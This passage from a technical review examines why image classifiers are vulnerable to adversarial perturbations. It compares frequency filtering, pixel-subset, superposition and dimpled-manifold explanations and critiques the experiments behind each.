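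The appendix of *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* also reports that a CIFAR-10 network with a high-pass filter in front of it reached 93.8% accuracy on clean images, compared with 96.3% for an ordinary network. This result needs more caution because the filter, at the setting used, removes only one row and one column of the 32-by-32 grid of frequencies, about 6% of the total, which could leave most of the visible picture intact.

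High frequencies don't fully explain adversarial vulnerability either. Wang, Wu and colleagues smoothed the first-layer filters of an ordinary network so that it responded less to fine detail. Accuracy on clean images fell from 85.6% to 63.1%, while accuracy rose only from 0.3% to 8.6% under PGD attacks with changes of about 8 brightness levels.

### Frequencies that matter for one class

A single radius treats every class alike, although the frequencies that identify zebras presumably differ from those that identify container ships. In *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020) instead scored frequencies one at a time, by removing each from an image and recording how far the network's score for the class fell. The lowest frequency mattered most in all the CIFAR-10 networks they compared, but the middle and high frequencies hardly mattered in the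 adversarially trained ones.

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, used a similar score to look for what they call frequency shortcuts, small sets of frequencies that are enough for a network to recognise a particular class. For each of ten ImageNet classes, they removed each frequency in turn from the class's images, ranked the frequencies by how much the loss rose, and kept the top 5%. They then filtered test images of all ten classes to keep only those frequencies. If the frequencies are a shortcut, the network should still recognise images of that class and also classify other images as that class.

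With the zebra filter, a ResNet-18 still recognised 80% of zebras and labelled 12% of the other images "zebra". With the container-ship filter, it recognised 54% of container ships and labelled 19% of the other images "container ship". With the wagon filter, it recognised no wagons. The same network confidently labelled a person in zebra-patterned clothes "zebra". Stripes are a semantic feature, so a frequency shortcut can be a pattern that people see. The researchers describe the shortcuts as textures, shapes or colours that a person would not rely on alone.

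A filter that preserves a class well can also cause many false alarms. With images passed through the Siamese-cat filter, one ResNet-18, trained on images with altered textures to make it rely more on shape, recognised 98% of Siamese cats but also gave that label to 55% of all other images. The filter may hold real information about cats, but it also pushes images towards that label whatever they show.

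The researchers also tested whether shortcuts carry over to a vision transformer, which is not built mainly from convolutions. The transformer recognised 82% of Siamese cats and 92% of container ships through filters computed for the shape-oriented ResNet-18. The cat result supports their claim that networks share shortcuts, but the ship result does not, because the ResNet-18 recognised only 6% of ships through the same filter.

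Scoring frequencies singly misses combinations that work only together, and it is slow. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, replaced it with a coarse-to-fine search:

1. Divide the frequency grid into large patches and draw many random sets, each containing 60% of the patches.
2. Filter training images with each set and record the network's loss for each class.
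3. Keep the sets with the lowest loss for each class, divide them into smaller patches and draw again.

After six rounds, about 5% of the grid remains. The search takes 220 hours for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, compared with an estimated 8,500 for the older method. On the ten-class set, a ResNet-18 recognised 90% of oxen and 88% of airliners with filters from the new search, but only 2% and 8% with the older method's filters. However, a search that rewards low loss for one class can favour filters that make everything look like that class, and this can't be ruled out from recognition rates alone.

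On the full ImageNet, very strong shortcuts were rare in the ResNet-18. Only one class, "window screen", stayed above 90% recognition after filtering. The network recognised 94% of the filtered window-screen images but only 66% of the unfiltered ones. A window screen is a fine mesh, so the repeating texture is arguably what defines it.

These shortcuts also differ from non-robust features. Under a one-step attack that changed pixels by up to 4 brightness levels, networks were more accurate on classes with shortcuts than on classes without them. The researchers attribute this to textures that the attack barely alters, but the shortcut classes were also easier to classify before the attack, which probably explains part of the difference.

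Networks also don't always pick the most predictive frequencies. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) examined six fields, including tissue slides, textiles and galaxies, where the information is in fine, repeated patterns. Networks learned from low frequencies even though higher ones predicted the class better. Large pretrained vision models could have the same problem, and lowering the image resolution made it worse.

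### Keeping 5% of the pixels

Removing pixels shows more directly what a network needs. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for sufficient input subsets, which are minimal sets of pixels that keep a network confident in its answer when all other pixels are blank. The procedure for a CIFAR-10 image is as follows.

1. Take a trained network and note the class it predicts for the full image.
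2. Blank each remaining pixel in turn, replacing it with the average value over all images, and measure the network's confidence in that class.
3. Permanently blank the pixel whose loss reduces confidence least.
4. Repeat until no pixels are left. The order of removal ranks every pixel, with the most important ones last.

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so this takes about half a million runs of the network per image. ImageNet images are far too large for that, so the researchers used the gradient to estimate which pixels mattered least and blanked many at a time.

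When the networks classified a CIFAR-10 image with 99% confidence, fewer than 5% of its pixels were enough, on average, to reach the same confidence. The researchers then kept about 51 pixels (5%) of every training and test image, in their original colours. They trained new networks on the reduced training images and tested them on the reduced test images.

| Network design | Full images | Chosen 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels |
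|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 95.2% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

Four people classifying images from only the chosen 5% of pixels got 19.2% right on average, compared with roughly 94% for people shown full images. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network trained on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, while the original network reached 77.5% with full images.

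Carter and colleagues used a trained network to choose 51 pixels separately for each image, including each test image, keeping those that best supported the network's own prediction. A new network could learn to read that prediction from the pixels' positions, so the pixels' colours may not contain nearly everything a classifier needs. Choosing pixels for the predicted class rather than the true one keeps the correct answer from leaking in when the first network was wrong. But the prediction itself can still leak in, and it is right about 95% of the time. Painting all the surviving pixels the same colour and retraining would show how much the positions reveal.

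Random pixels avoid this problem because no network selected them. They still give about 50% accuracy, five times the rate of guessing. Some of that accuracy must come from ordinary visible properties, such as a blue background. The researchers suggest that these properties also helped the human participants.

The remaining pixels are easy to inspect but harder to understand. To classify one ImageNet pizza, the network needed the outline of the plate and the table around it rather than the pizza. It needed some bamboo for a giant panda and patches of sky for a traffic light. Across ImageNet, the chosen pixels clustered near the image edges. However, the choice of pixels depends partly on the search procedure. In the CIFAR-10 ResNet-20, many chosen pixels lay along the bottom border because of how the procedure broke ties.

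An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network also confidently classified sparse sets of pixels that look meaningless to people, so the method does not specifically isolate non-robust features.

### Directions in a linear model

Goh's frog-and-truck analysis comes closest to showing individual features. Each of his directions is a list of pixel weights that can be displayed as a small picture. He finds the directions by applying linear algebra to the images, without a trained network.

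Of the two scores he gave each direction, usefulness and robustness, the second depends only on how widely the images spread along it. For an attack with a limited Euclidean length,

shift caused by the attack, in standard deviations = ε / λ

where ε is the length of the attack and λ is the standard deviation of the images along that direction. If λ is 5, an attack of length 0.5 shifts the feature by a tenth of a standard deviation. If λ is 0.05, the same attack shifts it by ten. Photographs vary much less in their fine detail than in their broad areas of light and dark, which explains why the high-frequency directions were so easy to disturb.

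A deep network can respond to a pattern wherever it appears in the picture, or only when another pattern is present. A single direction in pixel space is easier to understand, but it can't capture either behavior.

### Separating the channels of a deep network

Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, tried to sort the features inside a deep network. They worked mainly with adversarially trained networks and looked at the channels of the last convolutional layer. Each channel is the output of one learned filter. For each image, they added random noise to every channel and adjusted the noise levels σ to minimise

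loss for the correct label + β × information penalty

The penalty is smallest when the noise in each channel matches the channel's natural variation, and β sets its weight. A channel is classed as robust if it could carry more noise than the largest natural variation in the layer, and as non-robust otherwise. One group of channels is then set to zero, and the rest of the network classifies the image from the other group.

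| Channels kept (VGG-16, CIFAR-10) | Clean images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7% | 44.7% |
| Robust only | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Non-robust only | 34.8% | 20.6% |

Removing channels should not raise a classifier's accuracy from 79.7% to 99.9%, as it does in the middle row. The accuracy almost certainly rises because the procedure uses each test image's correct label to choose the noise levels, so the choice of channels already depends on the answer. Accuracy under attack is high for the same reason, since the channels were selected using the clean image and its correct label. These figures therefore do not measure how well robust features predict the label.

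Kim and colleagues also generated pictures to represent each group of channels, and report that the pictures for both groups look meaningful to people. Those for the non-robust channels tended to resemble the wrong class that the attacked network chose. If that held generally, non-robust features would be more meaningful to people than Ilyas and colleagues supposed. But adversarial training discourages networks from using non-robust features, so an adversarially trained network is poorly suited to studying them.

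### Sparse autoencoders

The newest approach, from interpretability research, uses sparse autoencoders. Many researchers in this field think networks store more features than they have units by letting the features overlap, which is called superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate the overlapping features. It learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each set of activations as a sum of only a few of them. People can then look at the images that activate each direction most strongly.

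Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained sparse autoencoders on activations from four stages of ResNet-18 networks for ImageNet. With the same number of directions available at a time, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of adversarially robust networks more accurately than those of non-robust networks. One would expect this if robust networks contain fewer features, but the evidence is indirect because nobody can count the features of a real network, and activations might be easier to rebuild for other reasons.

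Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tested which features adversarial training removes, using a toy network with 20 hidden units trained to reproduce 100 inputs. He made 30 inputs strong and 70 weak, and treated the weak ones as non-robust. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak inputs at all four levels of sparsity he tried. Ordinary training kept all 100 at two of these levels.

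The match is perfect, but it would be hard to avoid in this set-up. A strong input is 30 times as large as a weak one and counts about 900 times as much in the squared error. The permitted attack is also roughly five times larger than the highest value a weak input can take. The toy network reproduces its input, so none of its features predicts a class. Elimadi proposes applying sparse autoencoders to real models next. That could eventually produce a list of separate non-robust features that people can examine one by one, which the relabelling experiments do not provide.

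### How the methods compare

| Method | What it isolates | What people can inspect | Trains a new classifier on the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled adversarial images | Whatever predictive patterns the attack changes | Altered images and noise-like differences | Yes |
| Single-band training | One range of frequencies, the same for every image | Filtered images, if necessary amplified | Yes |
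| Frequency shortcuts | A small set of frequencies for each class | Maps of the frequencies and filtered images | No |
| Sufficient input subsets | A few pixels, different for each image | The surviving pixels | Yes |
| Linear directions | Single weighted sums of pixel values | Each feature as a picture, with two scores | No, but scores each feature against the labels |
| Information bottleneck | Channels in one layer, chosen for each image | Generated pictures | No |
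| Sparse autoencoders | Directions in a layer's activations | The images that activate each direction most | No |

Training a new classifier on selected features is convincing evidence that they are predictive only if the selection did not already encode the label. Pixels chosen using a trained network are weaker evidence because the choice of pixels can itself reveal the label. Single-band training, the random-pixel baseline and Goh's linear directions do not use a trained network to select what to keep. Of these, severe high-pass filtering on ImageNet provides the best evidence that photographs themselves contain predictive patterns that people can barely see.

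## Whether the extracted signal belongs to the data or to the model

Filtering shows that photographs contain faint predictive patterns, but it does not show that adversarial attacks exploit them. An attack is computed from one trained network, so the change it makes could reflect something in the photographs or something peculiar to that network's weights. A new network trained only on altered images, with labels shifted so that the visible content points to the wrong class, still classifies 43.7% of untouched CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and any explanation has to account for this result.

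A pattern belongs to the data, in the strict sense, if it predicts the label in untouched photographs and any capable learner could find it there. It belongs to the model if it depends on one network's weights and would disappear if training started again from different random numbers. Much of the evidence falls between these two, because it concerns patterns that all networks of a similar design pick up when people train them in a similar way. (A pattern can also be an artefact, which an instrument or processing method and the world produce together.)

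### Perturbations that fool only one network

A perturbation is the change that an attack adds to an image. Nakkiran set out to make perturbations that exploit only the quirks of a single network. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the target, then ten more from different random starting weights. Each step of his attack lowers the sum

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

Here f is the target network, t is the wrong class, the fᵢ are the ten other networks and y is the correct class. The first term pushes f towards t, and the second keeps the other ten networks on y. A change that made networks in general more likely to classify the picture as t would raise the second term, so the search has to find a change that affects only f.

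He then tested the results on a newly trained network that he had not used in the search, and used them to repeat the shifted-label experiment. Each pixel value could change by at most 8 brightness levels.

| Attack | Fools the target | Fools a fresh network | New network gives the true class | New network gives the shifted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
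| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

With a Euclidean limit of 2.5 instead, his perturbations fooled the target network 99.3% of the time and a fresh network 1.7% of the time, and the new network trained on the perturbed images had an accuracy of 2.8%. So invisible changes can fool one network almost every time, while another network trained on them learns almost nothing about the classes the images were pushed towards.

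They may not be empty, though. The second term rewards changes that make the ten other networks more confident in the correct class, so a frog labelled "horse" may end up with extra frog patterns. Those would reinforce the visible rule, which may partly explain why the new network gave the shifted class so much more often than it did with PGD. Crawford and colleagues avoided this problem by also running the experiment with random labels, where extra frog patterns don't help predict the label. Their new network reached 11.3% with random labels, close to the 10% expected from guessing, and 7.8% with shifted labels.

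In the reply printed with Nakkiran's article, the original team said they had meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not all. They also pointed out that the perturbations from which a model learns nothing are the ones that do not transfer, as their account would predict. Both points are fair, but the team gives up the simplest reading of their title and leaves open how many ordinary adversarial examples come from useful features.

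### Fragility without any hidden pattern

Nakkiran also built a dataset with no hidden features. Every image is the size of a CIFAR-10 picture and either all white (+1) or all black (−1). He added random noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel value and mislabeled one image in ten. Average brightness separates the two kinds of image perfectly, even after any attack that changes each pixel value by less than 0.9.

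He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 then flipped its prediction on almost every test image, while the brightness rule can withstand changes 90 times as large.

The wrong labels cause this fragility. A white image labelled "black" differs from the correctly labelled white images around it only in its pixel noise. To fit it, the network has to switch from one answer to the other over a tiny distance, and it has to do this for about a thousand images. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels. This kind of fragility comes entirely from training, but the example does not establish how much of it exists in networks trained on photographs.

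### Measuring how specific a perturbation is

Crawford and colleagues tried to estimate the proportions in ordinary attacks. They trained four networks with the same design and settings as the attacked one but different random starting weights, and averaged their outputs. The score for a perturbation is

score = D(output on the original image, output on the altered image) / typical D between the two classes

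D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of class probabilities differ. The denominator is the average distance between untouched images of the original class and those of the target class. A score near 1 means that the other networks' predictions changed as much as they would if a real image of the target class replaced the original. A score near 0 means that they hardly changed, and the perturbation counts as an adversarial bug.

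For an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the share of successful attacks with a score below 0.10 fell steeply as the permitted change grew:

| Largest change per pixel value | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 level | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3 levels | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5 levels | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8 levels | 0.7% | 0.2% |

On SVHN, the share fell from 34.7% at 3 levels to 1.2% at 16. Crawford and colleagues conclude that exploiting bugs takes smaller changes than exploiting predictive patterns, and that PGD mostly exploits predictive patterns once larger changes are allowed.

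Part of the decline may come from the measure itself. A network that is very confident about an image barely changes its output until the image gets close to a decision boundary. A shared pattern added at low strength could therefore change the attacked network's prediction but barely affect the outputs of the other four, so it would be counted as a bug. At higher strength, the same pattern would change all five outputs. The 64.3% at 1 level is probably too high for this reason.

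The score also can't establish that a pattern belongs to the data in the strict sense. The other four networks share the attacked network's design, training method and training images, so a weakness that comes from any of these would look like a feature of the data.

Data augmentation provides evidence that does not depend on the score. The attacked network had been trained on images with random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, so whatever it learned from the data should survive them. Crawford and colleagues applied the same random changes to finished adversarial examples, with a limit of 16 levels. Ordinary PGD examples still received the target label 95.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for examples made with Nakkiran's method, of which 85.7% returned to their correct label. These results are two extremes, since Nakkiran's method deliberately rules out transfer, and the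 researchers expect most perturbations to fall between them.

They also reduced one kind without the other by using sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network so that its loss stays low when its weights are changed slightly. At 3 levels, this cut the share of low-scoring attacks from 39.6% to 16.2%. But the average change needed to alter patterns that the other networks share stayed at a Euclidean length of 0.38, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. If bugs and shared patterns were the same weakness at different strengths, one would expect both to respond.

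### Testing other ways of learning

If the patterns are in the photographs, a network that learns in some other way should be able to use them too. Li and colleagues tested this with three self-supervised methods, in which the network trains on images without labels:

- Contrastive learning makes two randomly cropped and recoloured versions of an image and trains the network to represent them alike.
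- Masked image modelling hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill them in.
- Diffusion models add random noise to an image and train the network to remove it.

They used activation matching to build a "robust" dataset from an adversarially trained supervised network and a "non-robust" one from an ordinary supervised network. They trained learners on each dataset using four methods, including supervised learning. They then trained a linear classifier on each learner's internal representation, using the same dataset and its labels, and tested it on unmodified photographs. A dataset's relative usefulness for a method is the resulting accuracy divided by the accuracy the same method achieves with ordinary images. Its cross-paradigm usefulness is the lowest relative usefulness across the four methods.

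On CIFAR-10, the overall score was 0.307 for the non-robust features and 0.791 for the robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the scores were 0.134 and 0.672. The 0.134 may be too high, because the overall score is supposed to be the minimum and the same table lists a contrastive score of 0.074 for the non-robust features. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to supervised learning and not "real" features.

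Faint patterns are hard to detect with this test, because masking, added noise and strong recolouring could all erase a signal only a couple of brightness levels deep. Changes in the non-robust dataset were also limited to a Euclidean length of 0.5, while those in the robust dataset had no limit. If pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, a change of length 0.5 makes up about 0.1% of the variation in a CIFAR-10 image. Representing it would barely reduce the error of a network trained to reconstruct images. Such a network will mostly represent the visible content, which in the non-robust dataset is unrelated to the label. A low score could therefore mean that the pattern is too faint for the method, even if the pattern predicts the class well.

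Some results in the paper's appendix are better evidence for its conclusion. Li and colleagues also made non-robust datasets using self-supervised networks as the source. On the contrastive version that started from random images, contrastive learners reached 41.80% and supervised learners only 22.18%. The contrastive score is compatible with erasure, because a contrastive network can only have learned patterns that survive its own cropping and recolouring. But erasure can't easily explain the much lower supervised score, since those learners had the labels and much milder augmentation.

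Attacks also transferred well between supervised networks of different designs, but poorly between a supervised and a contrastive ResNet. The poor transfer is partly due to how the attack is built. An attack that maximised the full contrastive loss reduced a classifier's accuracy from 78.51% to 70.31%. Removing only the random augmentation made no difference, but a simpler attack that only pushed the image's representation away from its original position reduced accuracy to 33.20%. An attack on the classification loss reduced it to 0.78%. Li and colleagues accept that the distinction between the methods isn't absolute.

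The 43.7% result therefore supports a claim about supervised learners, the only kind the relabelling experiment tested. It is much less certain that the same patterns are available to every kind of learner.

### The dimpled manifold

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) explains the relabelling result with geometry. Every CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, but realistic photographs fill only a thin surface, the image manifold, with perhaps a tenth or a hundredth as many dimensions. Most directions from a point on this surface lead to images that no camera would produce.

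According to Shamir and colleagues, photographs of cats and dogs lie on something like a flat sheet of paper floating in a room. The decision boundary, where the classifier is undecided, is like a second sheet lying almost on top of the first, rather than a wall cutting through it. This second sheet dips slightly below every cat and rises slightly above every dog. Training first brings it close to the photographs, which they call clinging, then slowly bends it to put each training image on the correct side, which they call dimpling. The shortest way across the boundary is straight up or down, so adversarial changes are small and look like noise.

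In the two-class version of the shifted-label experiment, we can place all untouched photographs at height 0. The first network classifies images above its boundary as "cat" and those below it as "dog".

1. The boundary is at −1 wherever there is a cat and at +1 wherever there is a dog.
2. The attack moves cats down to −2, where the network answers "dog", and dogs up to +2, where it answers "cat". The altered images get these labels.
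3. A new network now needs a boundary above the cat pictures at −2, because their label is "dog". If it also keeps a distance of 1, that boundary is at −1. By the same reasoning, its boundary is at +1 around the dog pictures.

The new network ends up with the same boundary as the first network. An unperturbed cat photograph at height 0 is above that boundary, so the new network classifies it as "cat". This result doesn't require a hidden pattern in the photographs, since they are all at the same height. The perturbations carry only the position of the first network's boundary.

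Step 3 of this account assumes a lot. The training images don't determine the new network's answer at height 0, and a wall through the paper with the two labels swapped would fit the altered images equally well. Nakkiran's perturbations also carry images across the first network's boundary with tiny, noise-like changes, and a network trained on the resulting images does learn the swapped rule. The drawing has only one vertical direction, but the real space has thousands. To fit Nakkiran's result, the account would have to explain why separately trained networks bend their boundaries along the same few vertical directions. That is very close to the problem of transfer, which Shamir and colleagues leave open.

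Their direct evidence for the two phases comes mainly from toy datasets with one- or two-dimensional manifolds, where they could draw the decision boundary during training. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, they found that the average distance from test images to the boundary dropped quickly over the first few passes through the data and then levelled off. They note that this distance was already small before training began, as is typical in high-dimensional spaces.

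They also split ordinary PGD perturbations into a part along the image manifold and a part perpendicular to it. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and rebuilds it. The part along the manifold often made visual sense. For instance, when the attack aimed to make the network classify an aeroplane as a ship, this part turned the ground blue like the sea. But on its own it hardly affected the network's output, while the perpendicular part alone nearly changed the answer.

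*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) offers another reading of the relabelling result. It proposes that perturbations contain features people can recognise, and that new networks learn the correct classes from these features. Shamir and colleagues also found recognisable content in perturbations, but it contributed little to fooling the network. They did not test whether a new network could still learn from it.

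An autoencoder compresses images partly by discarding fine detail. The discarded detail counts as perpendicular to the manifold, even if it appears in real photographs and predicts the class. Results from severe high-pass filtering on ImageNet suggest that such detail exists. A feature that is off the manifold in these experiments may therefore still be present in the data. Shamir and colleagues themselves suggest matching the perpendicular directions with the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, and they describe the two accounts as complementary.

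### Superposition

In superposition, features outnumber a layer's dimensions and overlap. If feature i has strength aᵢ and points in direction vᵢ, then what later layers read as feature j is

aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

The second part is interference, which stays small in ordinary images because few features are active at once. An attacker can activate many features slightly, choosing the signs so that all their contributions add up. If 100 features each overlap with "horse" by 0.05 and the attacker activates each by 0.1, the reading for "horse" rises by 0.5, although nothing in the picture looks more like a horse.

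*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, from August 2025, tests this first in toy networks like Elimadi's, with 100 inputs and 20 hidden units. The experimenters trained 30 networks, varying how often each input was present from always to one time in ten. Rarer inputs led to more overlap, and networks with more overlap were more vulnerable to attack, apart from a dip where features had settled into opposite pairs. For one type of attack, the correlation between overlap and vulnerability was about 0.99. Adversarial training reduced the overlap, so the effect runs in both directions.

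Superposition could not be controlled in an ImageNet ResNet-18, so the paper counts how many sparse-autoencoder features were active. PGD attacks raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a weaker single-step attack barely changed it. This fits the idea that strong attacks work by activating many features at once. To explain the relabelling result, the paper suggests that perturbations contain overlapping mixtures of features that really are useful, but it does not test this.

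Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, 2026, first released in October 2025) used a task where they could compute the correct answer after every attack. Each input lists several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct answer is the class with the highest total. The network has to pass this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes, so the directions that represent the classes overlap. PGD perturbations matched the direction the researchers calculated from these overlaps, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match.

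The match is weak evidence of superposition because the network is linear. The calculated direction is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, so PGD would follow it with or without superposition. The control is more informative. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded, because any change large enough to change the network's answer also changed the correct answer.

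The transfer experiment bears most directly on whether the signal belongs to the data or to the model. The researchers trained networks from different random starts on three kinds of data and tested attacks made for one network on another.

| Inputs in the training data | How similarly the networks arranged their features | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Varied freely | 5% |
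| Active in pairs | Partly fixed | 33% |
| Active together with neighbouring classes, in a circle | Nearly identical | 98% |

Networks learn to avoid overlap between features that often occur together, because those would interfere with each other most. When correlations in the data are strong, only one arrangement of features works well, so separately trained networks all learn it, and an attacker can exploit the same overlaps in each. In this account, the weakness comes from how networks store features, but the data determine which weakness they have. A high score on Crawford and colleagues' measure could arise in this way too, because the measure detects only that networks share a weakness.

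It is unclear how much of this applies to ordinary image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores of vision transformers and checked whether the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions, where accuracy was only 58.7%, and 0.16 with ten dimensions, where accuracy was 89.3%. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have hundreds of dimensions for ten classes and are still easy to attack. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can squeeze their activations into far fewer dimensions. The correlation was 0.79 when the activations effectively used six dimensions, but only 0.14 when they used 29. Overlap between classes in the last layer is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of vulnerability in typical networks. Overlap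 in earlier layers could be, but testing that would require finding the features there. The researchers claim only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

### Proofs that perturbations carry class information

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out what a perturbation contains in a case simple enough for a proof. There are two classes, yₙ = +1 or −1, and the network has a single hidden layer. It trains indefinitely on images that are nearly orthogonal, meaning that no training image has much in common with any other. An earlier theorem says that such a network classifies a new image z by the sign of

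the sum over all training images of λₙ yₙ ⟨xₙ, z⟩

where ⟨xₙ, z⟩ measures the similarity between training image xₙ and z, and the λₙ are positive weights. Each training image in effect votes for its own class, and similar images count for more.

The small change that raises this score most is proportional to the sum of λₙ yₙ xₙ, which adds all the training images of one class and subtracts all those of the other, each weighted by its λₙ. A perturbation that looks like noise can therefore be a faint overlay of the whole training set.

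The score of a second network trained on the altered images has two parts. One comes from the visible pictures and their wrong labels. The other comes from the perturbations and is proportional to the first network's score. If the labels are random, the contributions from the visible pictures largely cancel out. For a test image that is slightly similar to many training images, the first part scales as d/N and the second as d/√N, where d is the number of pixel values and N the number of training images. With enough images, the second part is larger, and the second network agrees with the first. The exceptions are test images that closely resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest. The result also holds when the perturbations are added to random noise instead of photographs, so that the second network is trained without any natural images.

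The theorem for photographs covers random labels. For flipped labels, the two-class equivalent of the stricter shifted-label experiment, Kumano and colleagues must also assume that ordinary classifiers concentrate on non-robust features. They leave open whether the class information in perturbations is robust. An overlay of all the aeroplane pictures minus all the frog pictures would probably have a blue tint, the kind of visible leak that Nakkiran and Goh worried about.

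*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) later dropped the requirement that images be orthogonal. The new proof holds for any data, any training time and an ordinary one-step gradient attack, but it requires a very wide hidden layer, whose width grows with the square of the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10 that square is about 9.4 million, although roughly 100 units were enough in the paper's experiments on artificial data. Weights in such wide networks barely move during training, so the theory describes networks that, unlike a ResNet, hardly develop new internal features.

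Under the theorem, the second network gives the same answer as the first on an image if simplified formulas for the two networks agree on that image and both give values far enough from zero. Both formulas are weighted votes of the same training images, so they will often agree. The proof doesn't require the first network to be right or the labels to mean anything, so it also applies to a network that has fitted random labels. It shows that perturbations can copy one network's behaviour into another, as Wallace proposed, but the copy is useful on new photographs only if the original network was.

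Results from simple models can also be misleading. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) describes a linear classifier that reaches perfect accuracy on clean test data even though an attacker has altered its training data so heavily that almost all of it is effectively mislabelled. This does not happen with CIFAR-10.

### Where the accounts predict different results

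The accounts differ most clearly on what should happen when a wider network is trained on the same images. If the fragile patterns are in the photographs, they remain useful for classification, and the wider network should be about as easy to attack. If superposition is the main cause, extra dimensions that reduce the overlap between features should make the network more robust. Stevinson and colleagues also say that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on what it overlaps with. If so, researchers could sort a dataset's features into robust and non-robust only for a particular network.

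The accounts also differ on what adversarial training changes. For Ilyas and colleagues, it makes a network stop using patterns that it would otherwise rely on. Shamir and colleagues expect the network to learn much the same boundary, but with deeper dimples. Under the superposition account, the network would represent fewer features, or the same features with less overlap. Comparing the features inside ordinary and adversarially trained networks could distinguish between these accounts, if researchers can list the features reliably.

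The two explanations also differ on when fragility should appear. If it comes from memorising wrong labels, as in the black and white images, it should appear late in training. On the dimpled-manifold account, it should appear early, while the boundary is still moving towards the photographs. Shamir and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 fit the early timing, which suggests that memorised labels are not the main reason ordinary classifiers are fragile.

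The predictions also differ for a source network trained on photographs with random labels. Such a network has no useful patterns, so a new network trained on its relabelled adversarial examples should do no better than chance at naming what is in a photograph. The wide-network theorem still predicts that the new network will often give the same meaningless answers as the source, as happened with 23 of Wallace's 32 points. If the source's quirks are like those Nakkiran isolated, the two networks should agree barely more often than chance.

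## What makes training pick up non-semantic features

A photograph contains many patterns that predict its label, and a trained network uses only some of them. Which ones it uses depends on the images, the order in which training reduces the loss, and settings the developers choose. The best evidence comes from experiments that change one of these conditions and hold the others fixed. Comparisons between finished networks are weaker evidence because those networks usually differ in several ways.

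### Easy features and predictive features

Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a given network can extract the feature. Researchers can't freely set either one in photographs, so they vary them in artificial data.

In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen trained a small five-layer network on lists of 32 zeros and ones. The first 16 digits encoded an easy feature, which can be computed with a single weighted sum. The other 16 encoded a hard feature based on exclusive-or, which depends on a combination of digits. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy feature did from 50% to 100%. They measured reliance on each feature by testing the network on data where the other didn't predict the label. The network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature matched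 the label only 80% of the time.

This was a controlled experiment, so predictivity alone cannot explain the preference. But the 80% figure is specific to the set-up, which had only 256 training examples. A larger training set might have made the hard feature easier to learn.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, turned availability into a number that they could adjust. Each example starts as two numbers, a core feature z₁ and a shortcut feature z₂, which both tend to have the same sign as the label. The network receives

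x = a₁ z₁ w₁ + a₂ z₂ w₂

where w₁ and w₂ are random directions in a space of 100 inputs, and a₁ and a₂ set how strongly each feature appears. The core feature's sign matched the label 90% of the time. The two features were also correlated with each other, so even a perfect classifier would make some use of the shortcut. The researchers therefore defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's, on a scale from −1 to 1.

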